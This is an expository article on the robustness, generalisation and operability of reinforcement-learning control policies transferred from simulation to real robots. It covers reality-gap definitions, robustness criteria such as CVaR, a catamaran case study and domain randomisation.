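# Robustness, generalisation and operability of learned control policies in real environments

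## What changes when a learned policy leaves the simulator?

A control policy is a rule that turns a machine's sensor readings into motor commands. In a learned policy, the rule is usually a neural network, and a computer finds it by trial and error instead of an engineer writing it. Most of this training happens in simulation, because real robots are slow, expensive and breakable. The policy then has to control a real machine in conditions that differ from the simulator and vary from place to place, and people have to be able to switch the machine on and off. Researchers call this move *sim-to-real transfer*. Its success depends on how well the policy tolerates disturbance (robustness), how well it works in conditions absent from its training (generalisation) and how well people can run it on real hardware (operability).

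### Learning by reward

Most such policies are trained with reinforcement learning. At each moment the machine and its surroundings are in some *state*, which includes where every part is, how fast it moves and how slippery the floor is. The policy receives an *observation*, which is what the sensors report rather than the state itself, and outputs an *action*, a command to the motors. The environment then moves to a new state, and a scoring rule written by the designers assigns a *reward*, a number that is high when the machine does what they want. The sum of the rewards over a run is the *return*. The learning algorithm adjusts the network over millions of steps to increase the return.

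*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) describes the ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints. Each action is a set of twelve joint positions, sent fifty times a second. The robot takes 45 measurements of its own body, covering speed, tilt, joint angles, joint speeds and torques, and none of these covers the ground ahead. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) reports training two-legged robots to walk using a reward with fewer than ten terms. The policy is rewarded for matching the commanded speed and turning rate and for every step without a fall, and penalised for leaning, crossing its feet or changing its commands abruptly.

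Zhao, Peña Queralta and Westerlund (2020), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gave three reasons for training policies in simulation: the algorithms need a huge number of attempts, real attempts are slow and expensive, and a half-trained policy can do dangerous things. These reasons still hold, and failed attempts in simulation cost only the electricity to run them. Speed has since become the most striking advantage. Seo and colleagues trained a walking policy in 15 minutes by running thousands of simulated humanoids in parallel on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *XMimic and XSoma*, report training a humanoid to walk on rough terrain in 0.77 minutes on four H100 data-centre processors.

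Fast training matters because teams usually have to train more than once. As Seo and colleagues describe, they train a policy, run it on the robot, discover something the simulator got wrong, correct the simulator and train again. Now that training can take minutes, work on the physical robot is increasingly the slowest part of this loop.

### The decision process

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, written $\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, R, \gamma)$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. The transition model $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. "Markov" means that, once the present state is known, earlier states and actions don't affect what happens next. $R$ is the reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, gives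 less weight to later rewards.

A robot never sees its full state, so the more honest model is the *partially observable* version. It adds a set of possible observations $\mathcal{Z}$ and a sensor model $O$, which gives the observation that each state produces. Since one observation may fit many states, the policy $\pi$ acts on a belief $b_t$, a probability distribution over the states the robot might be in, built up from past observations and actions. In practice a compact summary of recent sensor data stands in for the belief. The expected return of a policy in an environment $\mathcal{M}$, over a run that ends at step $H$, is then

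$$J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, \pi(b_t))\right].$$

The discount factor is a practical setting as well as a mathematical convenience. Seo and colleagues found 0.97 helpful for following a commanded speed and 0.99 helpful for copying whole-body human motion. A reward a hundred steps ahead keeps about 5% of its value at 0.97 and about 37% at 0.99.

### Two different gaps

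The simulator and the real world are, in these terms, two decision processes, $\mathcal{M}_s$ and $\mathcal{M}_r$. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call the difference between them the *reality gap* and write its two main components as

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{M}_r}\left[ D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\right]$$

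$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{S}_r}\left[ D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

where $D$ is any measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. To read the dynamics gap $G_{\text{dyn}}$, take a state and an action that occur on the real machine, compare the simulator's prediction of the next state with what really follows, and average over many such pairs. The perception gap $G_{\text{perc}}$ does the same for sensor readings. Nobody has $T_{\text{real}}$ written down, so engineers estimate. One cheap method replays the commands from a logged real run inside the simulator and measures how far the two trajectories drift apart.

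The *performance gap* belongs to one particular policy:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\mathcal{M}_s, \mathcal{M}_r, \pi) = \left| J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi) \right|.$$

Aljalbout and colleagues state the aim of transfer as making this number small, but the real return also has to be good. A policy that succeeds in 40% of runs in both simulation and reality has no gap, while one that drops from 95% in simulation to 80% in reality has a gap of 15 points but is the better choice. The gap measures how far to trust the simulated score. Its absolute value doesn't show whether the policy scored higher in simulation or in reality. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, keep the sign by subtracting the real score from the simulated score, which will be useful below.

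No simulator can replicate reality exactly, but a large reality gap need not produce a large performance gap. The simulator may be wrong about situations the policy never enters, or about quantities that don't affect the task. A policy that acts on fresh observations many times a second can also correct errors after they appear, without having predicted them.

In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a robotic fish from ETH Zurich in a simulator that computes the force of the water from the body's velocity at that instant, so the simulated fish leaves no wake. The motor model was even less accurate. It treated the motor as almost perfectly stiff and instantaneous, with a position gain of 800, but later measurements gave a gain of 5.41 and a delay of about 14 milliseconds. The team then ran the policy on the real fish with no further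 training, which is called *zero-shot transfer*. In an outdoor pool, the fish came within 5 cm of 11 of 22 targets when undisturbed, and of 5 of 8 when the experimenters prodded it, released it spinning or stirred the water.

Their explanation is that the policy cannot move the tail freely. It sets the parameters of a rhythm generator with a capped frequency, which keeps the tail mostly within the range of motions the team used to fit the water model. In simulation, 97% of the power in the tail's velocity lay below 4 Hz, the top of that range, against 44% for a policy without the generator. The explanation is plausible, but the team never ran the policy without the generator on the fish. It is also not clear that the performance gap was small. The training schedule advanced only when the policy was reaching over 95% of its simulated targets, and in the pool it reached about half. The two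 figures are not directly comparable, because the experimenters placed the pool targets by hand, some of them outside the trained range. The fish is good evidence that a crude simulator can produce a working controller, but weaker evidence that scores in the simulator carry over to the real environment.

Conversely, a more accurate simulator can produce a worse policy. Singh studied a *learned simulator* for the ANYmal, a neural network that predicts the robot's next state and uses each prediction as the input for the next. He made 18 copies of a published simulator and trained each a little further on new data. All 18 predicted the test physics better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed. This may be partly because a policy practises inside such a model for a hundred steps at a stretch, which gives small errors time to grow.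 The study used a second, hand-built simulator in place of reality, with one robot trotting on flat ground, but it still shows that a smaller average error per step, which is what $G_{\text{dyn}}$ measures, does not guarantee a better policy.

### Where the mismatch comes from

Aljalbout and colleagues trace the reality gap to four sources. The first is dynamics, the physics of the robot and its surroundings. Simulators rarely include a battery, for example, but the torque a motor can deliver depends on the supply voltage, which sags under heavy load and changes with temperature and age. When the policy calls for a hard acceleration, the robot then gets less torque than the same command produced in training, and the shortfall is greatest when the robot is working at its limits.

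Perception covers everything between the world and the policy's input. A real depth camera's measurements become less precise with distance, and some are missing at the edges of objects. Many simulators add random noise of the same magnitude everywhere, and a policy trained on that noise may fail when whole patches of the image are missing.

Actuators turn a policy's output into motion, but real joints have *backlash*, a little free play in the mechanism that lets the motor turn slightly before the limb does. *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) compared policies for a small humanoid trained in simulation with and without backlash and joint springiness. The policies trained without these effects were brittle on the hardware.

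The remaining changes come from system design, which includes communications, safety mechanisms and software timing. For example, if a robot's wireless link drops messages for too long, a protective routine commonly slows the robot to a stop. Simulators almost never include this routine, so the policy isn't trained on the freezing or jerky fallback motion that it causes on the real machine.

These categories work better as a checklist than as a classification because they overlap. The survey lists backlash, for example, under dynamics, perception and actuation. The gap also changes over time. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a robot's physical parameters shift with temperature, humidity and wear, so a simulator that matched the robot in March may not match it in August.

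### Policies that exploit the simulator

Training turns simulator errors into a systematic bias. The learning algorithm reinforces whatever behaviour raises the return, whether the gain comes from accurate physics or a bug. Where the simulator is wrong in the policy's favour, behaviour shifts toward exploiting the error. The simulated score then tends to overstate real performance, and the overstatement may be largest for the most thoroughly optimised policy.

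In the classic case from indoor navigation, *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) tested nine navigation models in a laboratory and in a scanned copy of it in the simulator Habitat. In Habitat, a robot that hit a wall slid along it, so policies learned to take shortcuts by scraping past obstacles. The real robot stopped on contact. Across the nine models, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18, so ranking them in the simulator was almost useless for predicting their ranking in the room. Changing a few simulator settings raised the correlation to 0.844. Most researchers now turn sliding off, but according to *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025), it remained the simulator's default, and one published codebase still used it for training and testing.

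The loophole in the fish simulator comes from its thrust equations. Simulated thrust depends on the square of the tail's speed, which is proportional to amplitude times frequency, so halving the amplitude and doubling the frequency leaves thrust unchanged. In simulation, a policy that could command the motor directly settled on a tiny, rapid flutter. Limiting the motor's speed did not help, because the policy reached the same speed with an even smaller and faster stroke. Maloney and colleagues had no measurements in that range, so it is unknown whether the flutter would move a real fish.

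Simulator errors can also lower a policy's score. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2026) describes a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm places a can in a basket and lets go. The physics engine falsely detects a collision with the thin basket wall and corrects for it within a single 4-millisecond step, which raises the can's speed from 0.2 to 22 metres per second. The benchmark records a failure. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of one model's 44 failures involved such an event. With the fault repaired, the model succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before. A simulated score can therefore be too low as well as too high, which is why the performance gap should keep its sign.

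Da and colleagues sort such mismatches by whether they affect the observation, action, transition or reward in the decision process. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division to software agents built on language models. These agents act by calling other programs, and a transition gap may be a timeout that never occurred in training. The paper's example of an observation gap is a user who writes in Chinese to an agent trained mostly on English benchmarks. GPT-5's error rate in calling tools rose from 13.5% to 28.5% in this case, often because it filled in a correct value in the wrong language.

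### Three requirements

Designers assume *nominal conditions*, the circumstances they expect without any disturbance. Robustness is how well performance holds when sensing, commands, dynamics or timing depart from nominal by a stated amount. Generalisation is how well a policy performs in conditions or on tasks that were not in its training set. Operability is how easily people can run a policy on its hardware, and supervise, stop, restore and maintain it. The term comes from engineering standards and has no settled meaning in reinforcement learning.

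A hypothetical warehouse robot carries bins along aisles on two drive wheels, each 100 mm in radius, set half a metre apart. If the left wheel's radius wears down by 3 mm, that wheel covers only 9.7 metres while the right covers ten. The 0.3 m difference turns the robot by 0.6 radians, about 34 degrees, unless the policy corrects for it. The building and the task have not changed, so whether the robot still delivers its bins with 3 mm of wear, and how much wear would stop it from doing so, are questions of robustness.

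A failure of generalisation can occur when the robot, now fitted with a new wheel, is sent to a second warehouse with narrower aisles, a polished floor and skylights. Nothing is broken or pushing the robot about, but it will fail if its policy learned habits that only work in the first building, such as turning at a certain orange pillar.

Suppose the robot stops halfway down an aisle at three in the morning, and the only technician on shift did not help train the policy. She has to find out why it stopped, push it clear, restart it, and be sure that it will not set off as if it were still in its old position. A policy could pass every test of wheel wear and new buildings and still leave her unable to do this. The return $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ would not show the problem, because it has no term for the technician's work unless someone writes one into the reward.

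Operability is fairly distinct from robustness and generalisation, but those two overlap. The polished floor tests both, because its lower friction is a measurable departure from nominal and also a feature of a building the policy has never been in. The literature has never kept the two terms separate. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained policies at one mass and friction, tested them at others, and called the result "robustness and generalization". *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats a robust policy as one of two routes to generalisation, the other being a policy that adapts to its environment. *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control* (2021) suggests that the step from simulator to reality can itself be treated, to some extent, as another disturbance.

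Training also affects whether a test measures robustness or generalisation. If the warehouse team trains across simulators with randomly varied wheel wear (domain randomisation), 3 mm of wear is still a departure from nominal, but it is no longer new to the policy. A test at 8 mm, beyond anything in training, would test both robustness and generalisation. To interpret a published result, a reader therefore needs more than its label; they need to know what the testers varied, how far, and whether the training already covered that range.

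## What makes a policy robust, and how is it measured?

A claim that a policy is robust has to state what the policy tolerates, how much of it, and the criterion used to judge the result. For example, "robust to wheel wear" names only the disturbance, while "delivers 95% of its bins on average, with wheel wear anywhere between 0 and 3 mm" is a complete claim that another team can check.

Researchers often use the word more loosely. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey of machine learning in general, found the notion ill-defined and viewed differently across subfields. Usage is somewhat more consistent in reinforcement learning. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trace the term to Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya, who applied it to methods that allow for both disturbed inputs and modelling errors. Later surveys tie it to uncertainty about the dynamics,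 while Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez extend it to all the information the policy receives. A robot that copes with a heavy load but fails when its camera gets dirty is robust only by the narrower definition.

### Kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is a deliberate, measured departure from nominal conditions. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library for training and testing robust policies, sorts perturbations by where they enter the loop between policy and environment.

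For the warehouse robot, an observation perturbation could be noise in a wheel sensor. An action perturbation changes a command before it reaches the motor. A dynamics perturbation changes how the machine responds to the same command, as wheel wear or a heavy bin would. Latency delays a correct reading or command. Changes in task appearance include new lighting, an unfamiliar object on the shelf or a goal in a different place (Chen and colleagues call these shifts semantic). Finally, a perturbation can corrupt the reward, or the cost that tracks safety violations. A deployed policy has usually stopped learning and no longer uses its reward, so this last kind is harmful mainly during training, which is when the library applies it.

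The same physical quantity can also change in several ways. One task in the library is a simulated one-legged hopper whose "gear" sets how much torque each command produces. The testers can fix the gear at 80% of nominal for a whole run, let it slide from 100% to 80% over a thousand steps, or cycle it between 80% and 120%. They can draw random errors from a distribution, or use an adversary, a program that searches within a size limit for the error that most changes the policy's output. They can combine several perturbations, which in their tests did more harm than any one of them alone.

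The damage an error does therefore depends on more than its size. Suppose the warehouse robot's position readings are off by 5 cm. Averaging a hundred readings reduces the error to about half a centimetre if each error is random and independent of the last, but doesn't reduce it at all if the error is the same all day. An adversarial error is worse still, since it can point in the most harmful direction at every step. This is why Chen and colleagues specify how large each value is, how often it changes and on what schedule.

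### Average, worst case and worst fraction

The range of environments against which someone claims robustness is the *uncertainty set*, $\mathcal{U}$. A policy $\pi$ has an expected return $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ in each environment $\mathcal{M}$ of the set, and the testers have to reduce all these returns to one number. The simplest choice is the average,

$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim p}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right],$$

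where $p$ gives the probability of each environment. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, used this score for policies trained in randomised simulators. They contrasted it with the older engineering tradition of robust control, which focuses on the worst case:

$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \inf_{\mathcal{M} \in \mathcal{U}} J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi).$$

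The symbol $\inf$ means the lowest value over the set. This criterion needs no probabilities, but it depends heavily on which environments the set includes. If the set includes one environment in which every policy scores zero, the lowest possible score, all policies tie.

A third criterion, *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), lies between the two. It is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. For $K$ equally likely environments, with the returns sorted from lowest to highest and $k = \alpha K$,

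$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J_{(i)}(\pi).$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and with $k = 1$ it is the worst case.

Which of two policies is more robust can depend on the criterion and, for CVaR, on the fraction of worst cases averaged. Suppose policy A scores 100 in nine of ten equally likely worlds and 0 in the other, while policy B scores 80 in all ten. A has the better mean, 90 against 80, but B has the better worst case, 80 against 0. B also does better on the worst fifth, which is two worlds, where it averages 80 and A averages 50. On the worst half, A has one score of 0 and four of 100, so the two policies tie at 80. Any larger fraction favours A.

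The right criterion depends partly on whether a score of 0 means a late bin or an injured worker. It also depends on what the ten worlds are, which the average score of 90 does not show. If they are ten kinds of weather, every owner of policy A has a robot that fails one day in ten. If they are ten warehouses, the robot works for nine owners and never works for the tenth.

CVaR has a second interpretation, which connects it to errors in the designers' model of the world. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on an equivalent formula, which for a set of environments is

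$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(\pi) = \min_{w}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim p}\left[w(\mathcal{M})\, J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right], \qquad 0 \le w(\mathcal{M}) \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim p}[w(\mathcal{M})] = 1.$$

Here an adversary reweights the probabilities. With $\alpha$ at one fifth, it may make any world up to five times as likely, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. In the example, it raises the bad world's probability from 10% to 50%, which lowers A's average to 50. The worst-fifth score is therefore A's average if the designers had underestimated the bad world's probability by a factor of five. The paper applies the formula to the returns of single runs instead of whole environments, so bad luck within one environment counts too.

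Published robustness scores use different criteria. In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025), "robust return" is the average return over perturbations that did not occur in training. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) reports an average over a range of masses and frictions, and separately a worst case, found by freezing the trained policy and training a new adversary against it. A stronger adversary might reduce the return further, so the reported worst case may understate how badly the policy can perform.

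Sampling has the same weakness. Testers who pick five of the ten worlds at random miss the bad one half the time, and policy A then scores 100 by every criterion. Reusing the training environments also inflates the score. Muratore and colleagues showed that the best average achievable on a finite sample of simulators is, in expectation, at least as high as the best achievable over the full range, because the optimiser also fits the sample's peculiarities.

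### How performance falls

A single number also doesn't show how performance changes as a perturbation grows, so testers plot performance against the size of the perturbation, which gives a degradation curve. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of adversarial attacks, summarises the curve by the area under it, which is convenient but loses the shape. Suppose one policy scores 100, 80, 60 and 40 at four evenly spaced strengths, starting from none, and another scores 100, 100, 60 and 0. Both curves have an average height of 70, but the second policy is better under mild perturbation and useless under the strongest. Anyone deciding when to take the robot out of service needs to know which policy it has.

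The other common summary is retained performance, the perturbed score divided by the undisturbed one. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare seven vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that map camera images and a written instruction to robot commands. Each model attempted 40 simulated tasks undisturbed and then under 22 perturbations at three strengths. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of undisturbed runs. Across all the perturbations, each retained between 50% and 65% of its undisturbed success rate.

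The ranking of the models also changed. CogACT was one point behind AVA-VLA without perturbation (94% against 95%) but almost nine points ahead with it (58.3% against 49.7%). Rankings can also reverse depending on whether the loss is measured as a ratio or a difference. UniVLA fell from 79.0% to 39.7% and AVA-VLA from 95.0% to 49.7%. UniVLA lost fewer points (39 against 45), but AVA-VLA retained a larger share of its original score (52% against 50%). AVA-VLA was also more successful in both conditions, which matters more to a buyer than either measure of loss. The overall average also depends on which perturbations are included. Ten of the 22 affect vision, while only two change the physical scene.

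The models' success rates fell in very different patterns as the perturbations grew stronger. Under motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT retained 60.5% of its success at the mildest level, 28.6% at the middle level and 2.2% at the strongest, while TBD-VLA stayed near 68% at all three. When the instruction contained competing text, OpenVLA-OFT retained 0.5% at the mildest level, while five of the other models retained 60% or more. TBD-VLA's blur result is odd because it lost about a third of its success at the mildest level and almost nothing more at the stronger ones. No milder blur was tested, so the curve cannot show how much blur it took to cause that loss.

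Ratios work for success rates because zero success means something. Returns have no such natural zero. On the hopper, a policy that acts at random gets a return of about −20 and an expert about 3,234, and a designer could shift both by adding a constant to the reward. *RobustRLlib* therefore uses a normalised score,

$$S = 100\,\frac{\bar{R} - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the policy's mean return and the two reference returns stay fixed for every method. For the hopper they are the random and expert returns, so a return of 1,607 becomes a score of 50.

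The disturbance levels on the horizontal axis should also be compared with measurements from real hardware, since testers choose what counts as "mild" or "strong". For a two-armed robot task, *RobustRLlib* (Chen and colleagues) took the delay (83 milliseconds) and the command error (0.020 radians) from logs of the real hardware. Both values fell at the second of its four levels, so the first level is easier than reality and the last two are harder.

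Success rate also measures only whether the policy finished the task, not how. *CORE-RL* (2026) tested a policy trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on a simulated car under nine settings of mass and friction, with 10,000 episodes for each. With nominal mass and friction, the policy never failed the task but exceeded its safety limit in 20% of episodes. That figure was 18% with friction 25% lower and 22% with friction 25% higher. On a degradation curve, this consistently unsafe policy would look extremely robust, because changing the mass and friction makes so little difference.

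### A surface vessel under 14 conditions

*Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier, 2026) applies many of these ideas to a real catamaran. The boat is 1.35 metres long, has a thruster on each hull, and collects floating bottles by driving over them with a net between the hulls. The policy is a small neural network that took about ten minutes to train in simulation. It takes eight numbers as input (three velocities, the distance to the target, two numbers for the target's direction, and the last two commands) and outputs a command for each thruster.

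The team tested the policy in a second simulator with independently written physics, and on the water with no further training. Sunlight and glare vary between runs, which makes runs that depend on a real camera hard to compare. The team therefore replaced the camera with programmed target positions, which they passed through the camera's calibrated geometry. The 15 targets were 3, 6 and 9 metres away in each of five directions, up to 30 degrees off the bow. Testing each target under 14 conditions gave 210 simulated trials and 210 matching trials on the water.

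The team used six metrics. Normalised time is seconds per metre of initial distance. Normalised energy is the total thruster effort per metre, calculated from the commands rather than the battery. Excess rotation is any turning beyond what the vessel needs to face the target, and path deviation is the extra distance it travels. Final distance is how far from the target it passes, and success means passing within 15 cm. All six cover the first approach only, so a vessel that misses and comes back counts as a failure.

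To compare simulation with reality, the paper defines a gap for each metric $\Psi$ over $n$ trials:

$$\mathcal{G}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\Psi_s^i(\pi) - \Psi_r^i(\pi)\right|.$$

This is the performance gap from the previous section, calculated trial by trial, where $s$ denotes simulation and $r$ reality. The table gives the results for success, effort and rotation, with the simulated figure before each slash and the figure on the water after it.

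| Condition | Successes out of 15 | Effort per metre | Excess rotation (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 15 / 15 | 32.5 / 32.9 | 0.21 / 0.18 |
| Position estimate 100 ms late | 15 / 15 | 31.3 / 32.9 | 0.31 / 0.21 |
| Thruster rate limit missing from training | 14 / 11 | 58.5 / 64.4 | 2.22 / 2.15 |
| Late position and missing rate limit | 10 / 9 | 60.4 / 64.0 | 2.31 / 2.06 |
| Right thruster 10% weaker | 15 / 15 | 34.6 / 34.8 | 0.19 / 0.22 |
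| Right thruster 30% weaker | 15 / 15 | 40.6 / 40.2 | 0.21 / 0.23 |
| Right thruster 50% weaker | 15 / 14 | 52.2 / 53.1 | 0.31 / 0.32 |
| Load 10 cm off centre | 15 / 15 | 35.6 / 41.0 | 0.25 / 0.28 |
| Load 20 cm off centre | 15 / 15 | 39.1 / 42.1 | 0.34 / 0.25 |
| Target noise, 5 pixels | 15 / 15 | 32.8 / 34.0 | 0.28 / 0.20 |
| Target noise, 25 pixels | 15 / 15 | 32.7 / 35.1 | 0.38 / 0.29 |
| Target noise, 50 pixels | 15 / 15 | 32.5 / 33.6 | 0.50 / 0.36 |
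| Moderate combination | 15 / 15 | 38.6 / 45.6 | 0.33 / 0.33 |
| Strong combination | 15 / 15 | 57.1 / 54.9 | 1.04 / 0.63 |

The moderate combination is the 10% thruster loss, the load at 10 cm and 5-pixel noise. The strong one is the 30% loss, the load at 20 cm and 50-pixel noise.

Simulation and reality agree closely here, with a gap in final distance of mostly 2 cm or less. But the published gaps don't follow the paper's formula. They are differences between two averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel. With the late position and the missing rate limit, the simulated vessel missed five targets and the real one six, for a published gap in success of 0.07. If the two had no missed targets in common, the formula would give 0.73. The results therefore support using the simulator to predict averages, but don't show how well it predicts single runs.

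### Why the missing rate limit did so much harm

A microcontroller on the vessel limits how fast the thruster commands can change, so switching from full reverse to full forward takes up to two seconds. The device is proprietary, and the inertia of a hull in water makes this lag hard to spot from the vessel's motion. The team found it by measuring the electrical signal to the motor controllers while varying the commands. They added the limit to the simulator and trained the main policy with it. For two of the 14 conditions, they trained a separate policy without the limit.

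That second policy was trained in a simulator where thrusters respond at once, so it could turn hard and cancel the turn at the last moment. On the water, the cancelling thrust comes late. If the command changes at a steady rate, going from half forward to half reverse takes a second, and the thruster still pushes forward for the first half-second. At its working speed of about half a metre per second, the vessel covers 25 cm in that half-second, more than the 15 cm tolerance. The bow swings past the target, the next correction is also late, and the vessel zigzags. Excess rotation on the water was twelve times the nominal figure, effort almost doubled, and four of the 15 approaches missed.

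The vessel reached every target even with 50 pixels of target noise, five times the largest detection error in the team's field data. It passed as close on average as under nominal conditions, about 4 cm. One reason is that the effect of camera errors shrinks as the vessel approaches, unlike a lag in the thrusters. Batista and colleagues calculated that ordinary camera errors displace the target by about a metre when it is 6 metres away, but by less than 10 cm within 2 metres. The error is therefore largest while the vessel still has time to correct it. The noise also changed twice a second, so no single error lasted long.

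The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because the noise tests disturbed a policy trained with some sensor noise, while the rate-limit tests used a policy trained in a simulator that left out part of the real machine. The team never tested the main policy with a faster or slower limit than the one it trained on, so its tolerance for thruster lag is unknown. The study is strong evidence that this simulator needed an accurate thruster model, but it doesn't establish that actuator errors generally matter more than sensor errors. The team also warns against generalising its priorities to other tasks.

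The team claims that the missing limit is especially harmful when the position estimate is also late. In simulation, successes fell from 14 to 10 when the delay was added. On the water they fell only from 11 to 9, and rotation and effort were slightly lower than without the delay, so the field evidence for an interaction is weak.

The number of successes also depends on the criterion. A pass counted as a success only within 15 cm of the target, but the net can catch a bottle up to 30 cm from the vessel's centre. The policy trained without the limit passed 12 cm from the target on average, or 15 cm with the delay added, so some of its recorded misses would probably have been catches. A 30 cm threshold would not have reduced its zigzagging or its effort.

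### Success held while effort rose

The main policy reached every target in simulation and missed one on the water, so its success rate barely distinguishes the test conditions. Effort per metre on the water varied more, rising by 25% with the load 10 cm off centre, by 39% under the moderate combination and by 67% under the strong one, although the policy succeeded in all 15 attempts in each case. For the weakened thruster, the paper's text reports a rise of 20–25% at both 10% and 30% loss, but the rises calculated from its results table, which labels the 30% case "20", are 6% and 22%.

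If battery drain were proportional to effort, the strong combination would cut the vessel's range on one charge by 40%. An operator who measured only success would not notice this until the vessel ran out of power on the lake.

Effort also indicates how much reserve the machine has left. The policy compensates for a weak thruster by commanding more from it, which works until the command reaches its limit. The main policy reached that limit in its one miss, with the right thruster at half strength. The vessel needed strong reverse thrust on the right to turn sharply clockwise, but the command stayed at full reverse and produced only about 1 newton. The vessel passed too far from the target, then came round and reached it on a later approach. At 30% loss, the success rate had still been 100%, but effort was already well above nominal.

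The load conditions had some of the larger differences in effort between simulation and reality, which the authors attribute to drag and shifts in the centre of mass that the simulator did not capture. The perturbations also differed, which may explain some of the gap. In simulation, the team added 6.25 kg and increased one drag coefficient by half (or doubled it, in the stronger case), while on the water they attached a 5.2 kg weight.

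In five further runs with the real camera and real bottles, the vessel collected 35 of 40 bottles by itself. A person had to steer it by remote control to the other five, which had drifted out of the search area. The main cause was the separate module that chose the next target, rather than the learned controller. This module ignored bottles too far from the planned route and kept no record of those that had left the camera's view. All 14 earlier conditions used stationary targets, so they could not have revealed the problem.

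## How are policies trained to be robust, and how far does it work?

Most robust training adds disturbances to the simulator, so the policy trains with them before deployment. Depending on the method, these disturbances are drawn at random, calculated as the worst case, or generated by a second program that learns to make the policy fail.

### Domain randomisation

In domain randomisation, designers choose a range for each simulator parameter they are unsure of, such as mass, friction or delay. At the start of every training run, the computer draws a new value for each parameter and usually keeps it until the run ends. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average return across runs, the criterion $J_{\text{avg}}$ from the previous section. The policy does not receive the drawn values, so it must either behave in a way that works across the whole range or infer the values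 from how the machine responds.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration of dynamics randomisation on a real robot, a seven-jointed arm that pushed a puck to a target on a table. They randomised 95 parameters. The mass of each arm segment varied from a quarter to four times its default, and joint damping from a fifth to twenty times. They drew these values on a logarithmic scale, so half the default was as likely as double. Each command lasted 40 milliseconds plus a random extra delay, averaging between 1 and 8 milliseconds, and every sensor reading carried noise. Training used about 100 million simulated steps and took eight hours on a hundred processor cores.

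On the real arm, the main policy succeeded in 25 of 28 trials, while a policy trained without randomisation failed in all ten of its trials. But the main policy also had a memory of past states and actions, which the other policy lacked. A memoryless policy trained with randomisation is a fairer comparison, and it succeeded in 8 of 12 trials. Randomisation therefore seems to account for most of the improvement, although there were few trials.

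The team also retrained the main policy with one kind of randomisation switched off at a time. Successes on the real arm fell to 5 of 17 when training used a constant time between commands, and to 3 of 12 when it left out sensor noise. They fell less when training kept the puck's friction constant (13 of 27) or the segment masses constant (14 of 22). Timing was important here, as it was for the catamaran, and sensor noise was at least as important.

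More recently, Kadokawa, Alcantara Tacora and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a much larger machine, a 12-ton excavator that digs obstacles out of the ground (*Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation*). Before each dig, the policy receives a height map of the soil and a map of where the obstacle is visible. It outputs four numbers: two for where the bucket enters, one for how deep it goes and one for how far it drags. A fixed program turns these into a bucket movement.

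The simulator represented soil coarsely, as cubes about 20 cm across. The team varied the cubes' size, friction and mass (10 to 30 kg each). They also moved the simulated camera by up to 10 cm, tilted it by up to 10 degrees, and built obstacles out of one to eight joined boxes. The resulting policy removed the obstacle in over 90% of trials, both on the real excavator and in a second simulator with more accurate soil. Without the main randomisation, the success rate was below 20%.

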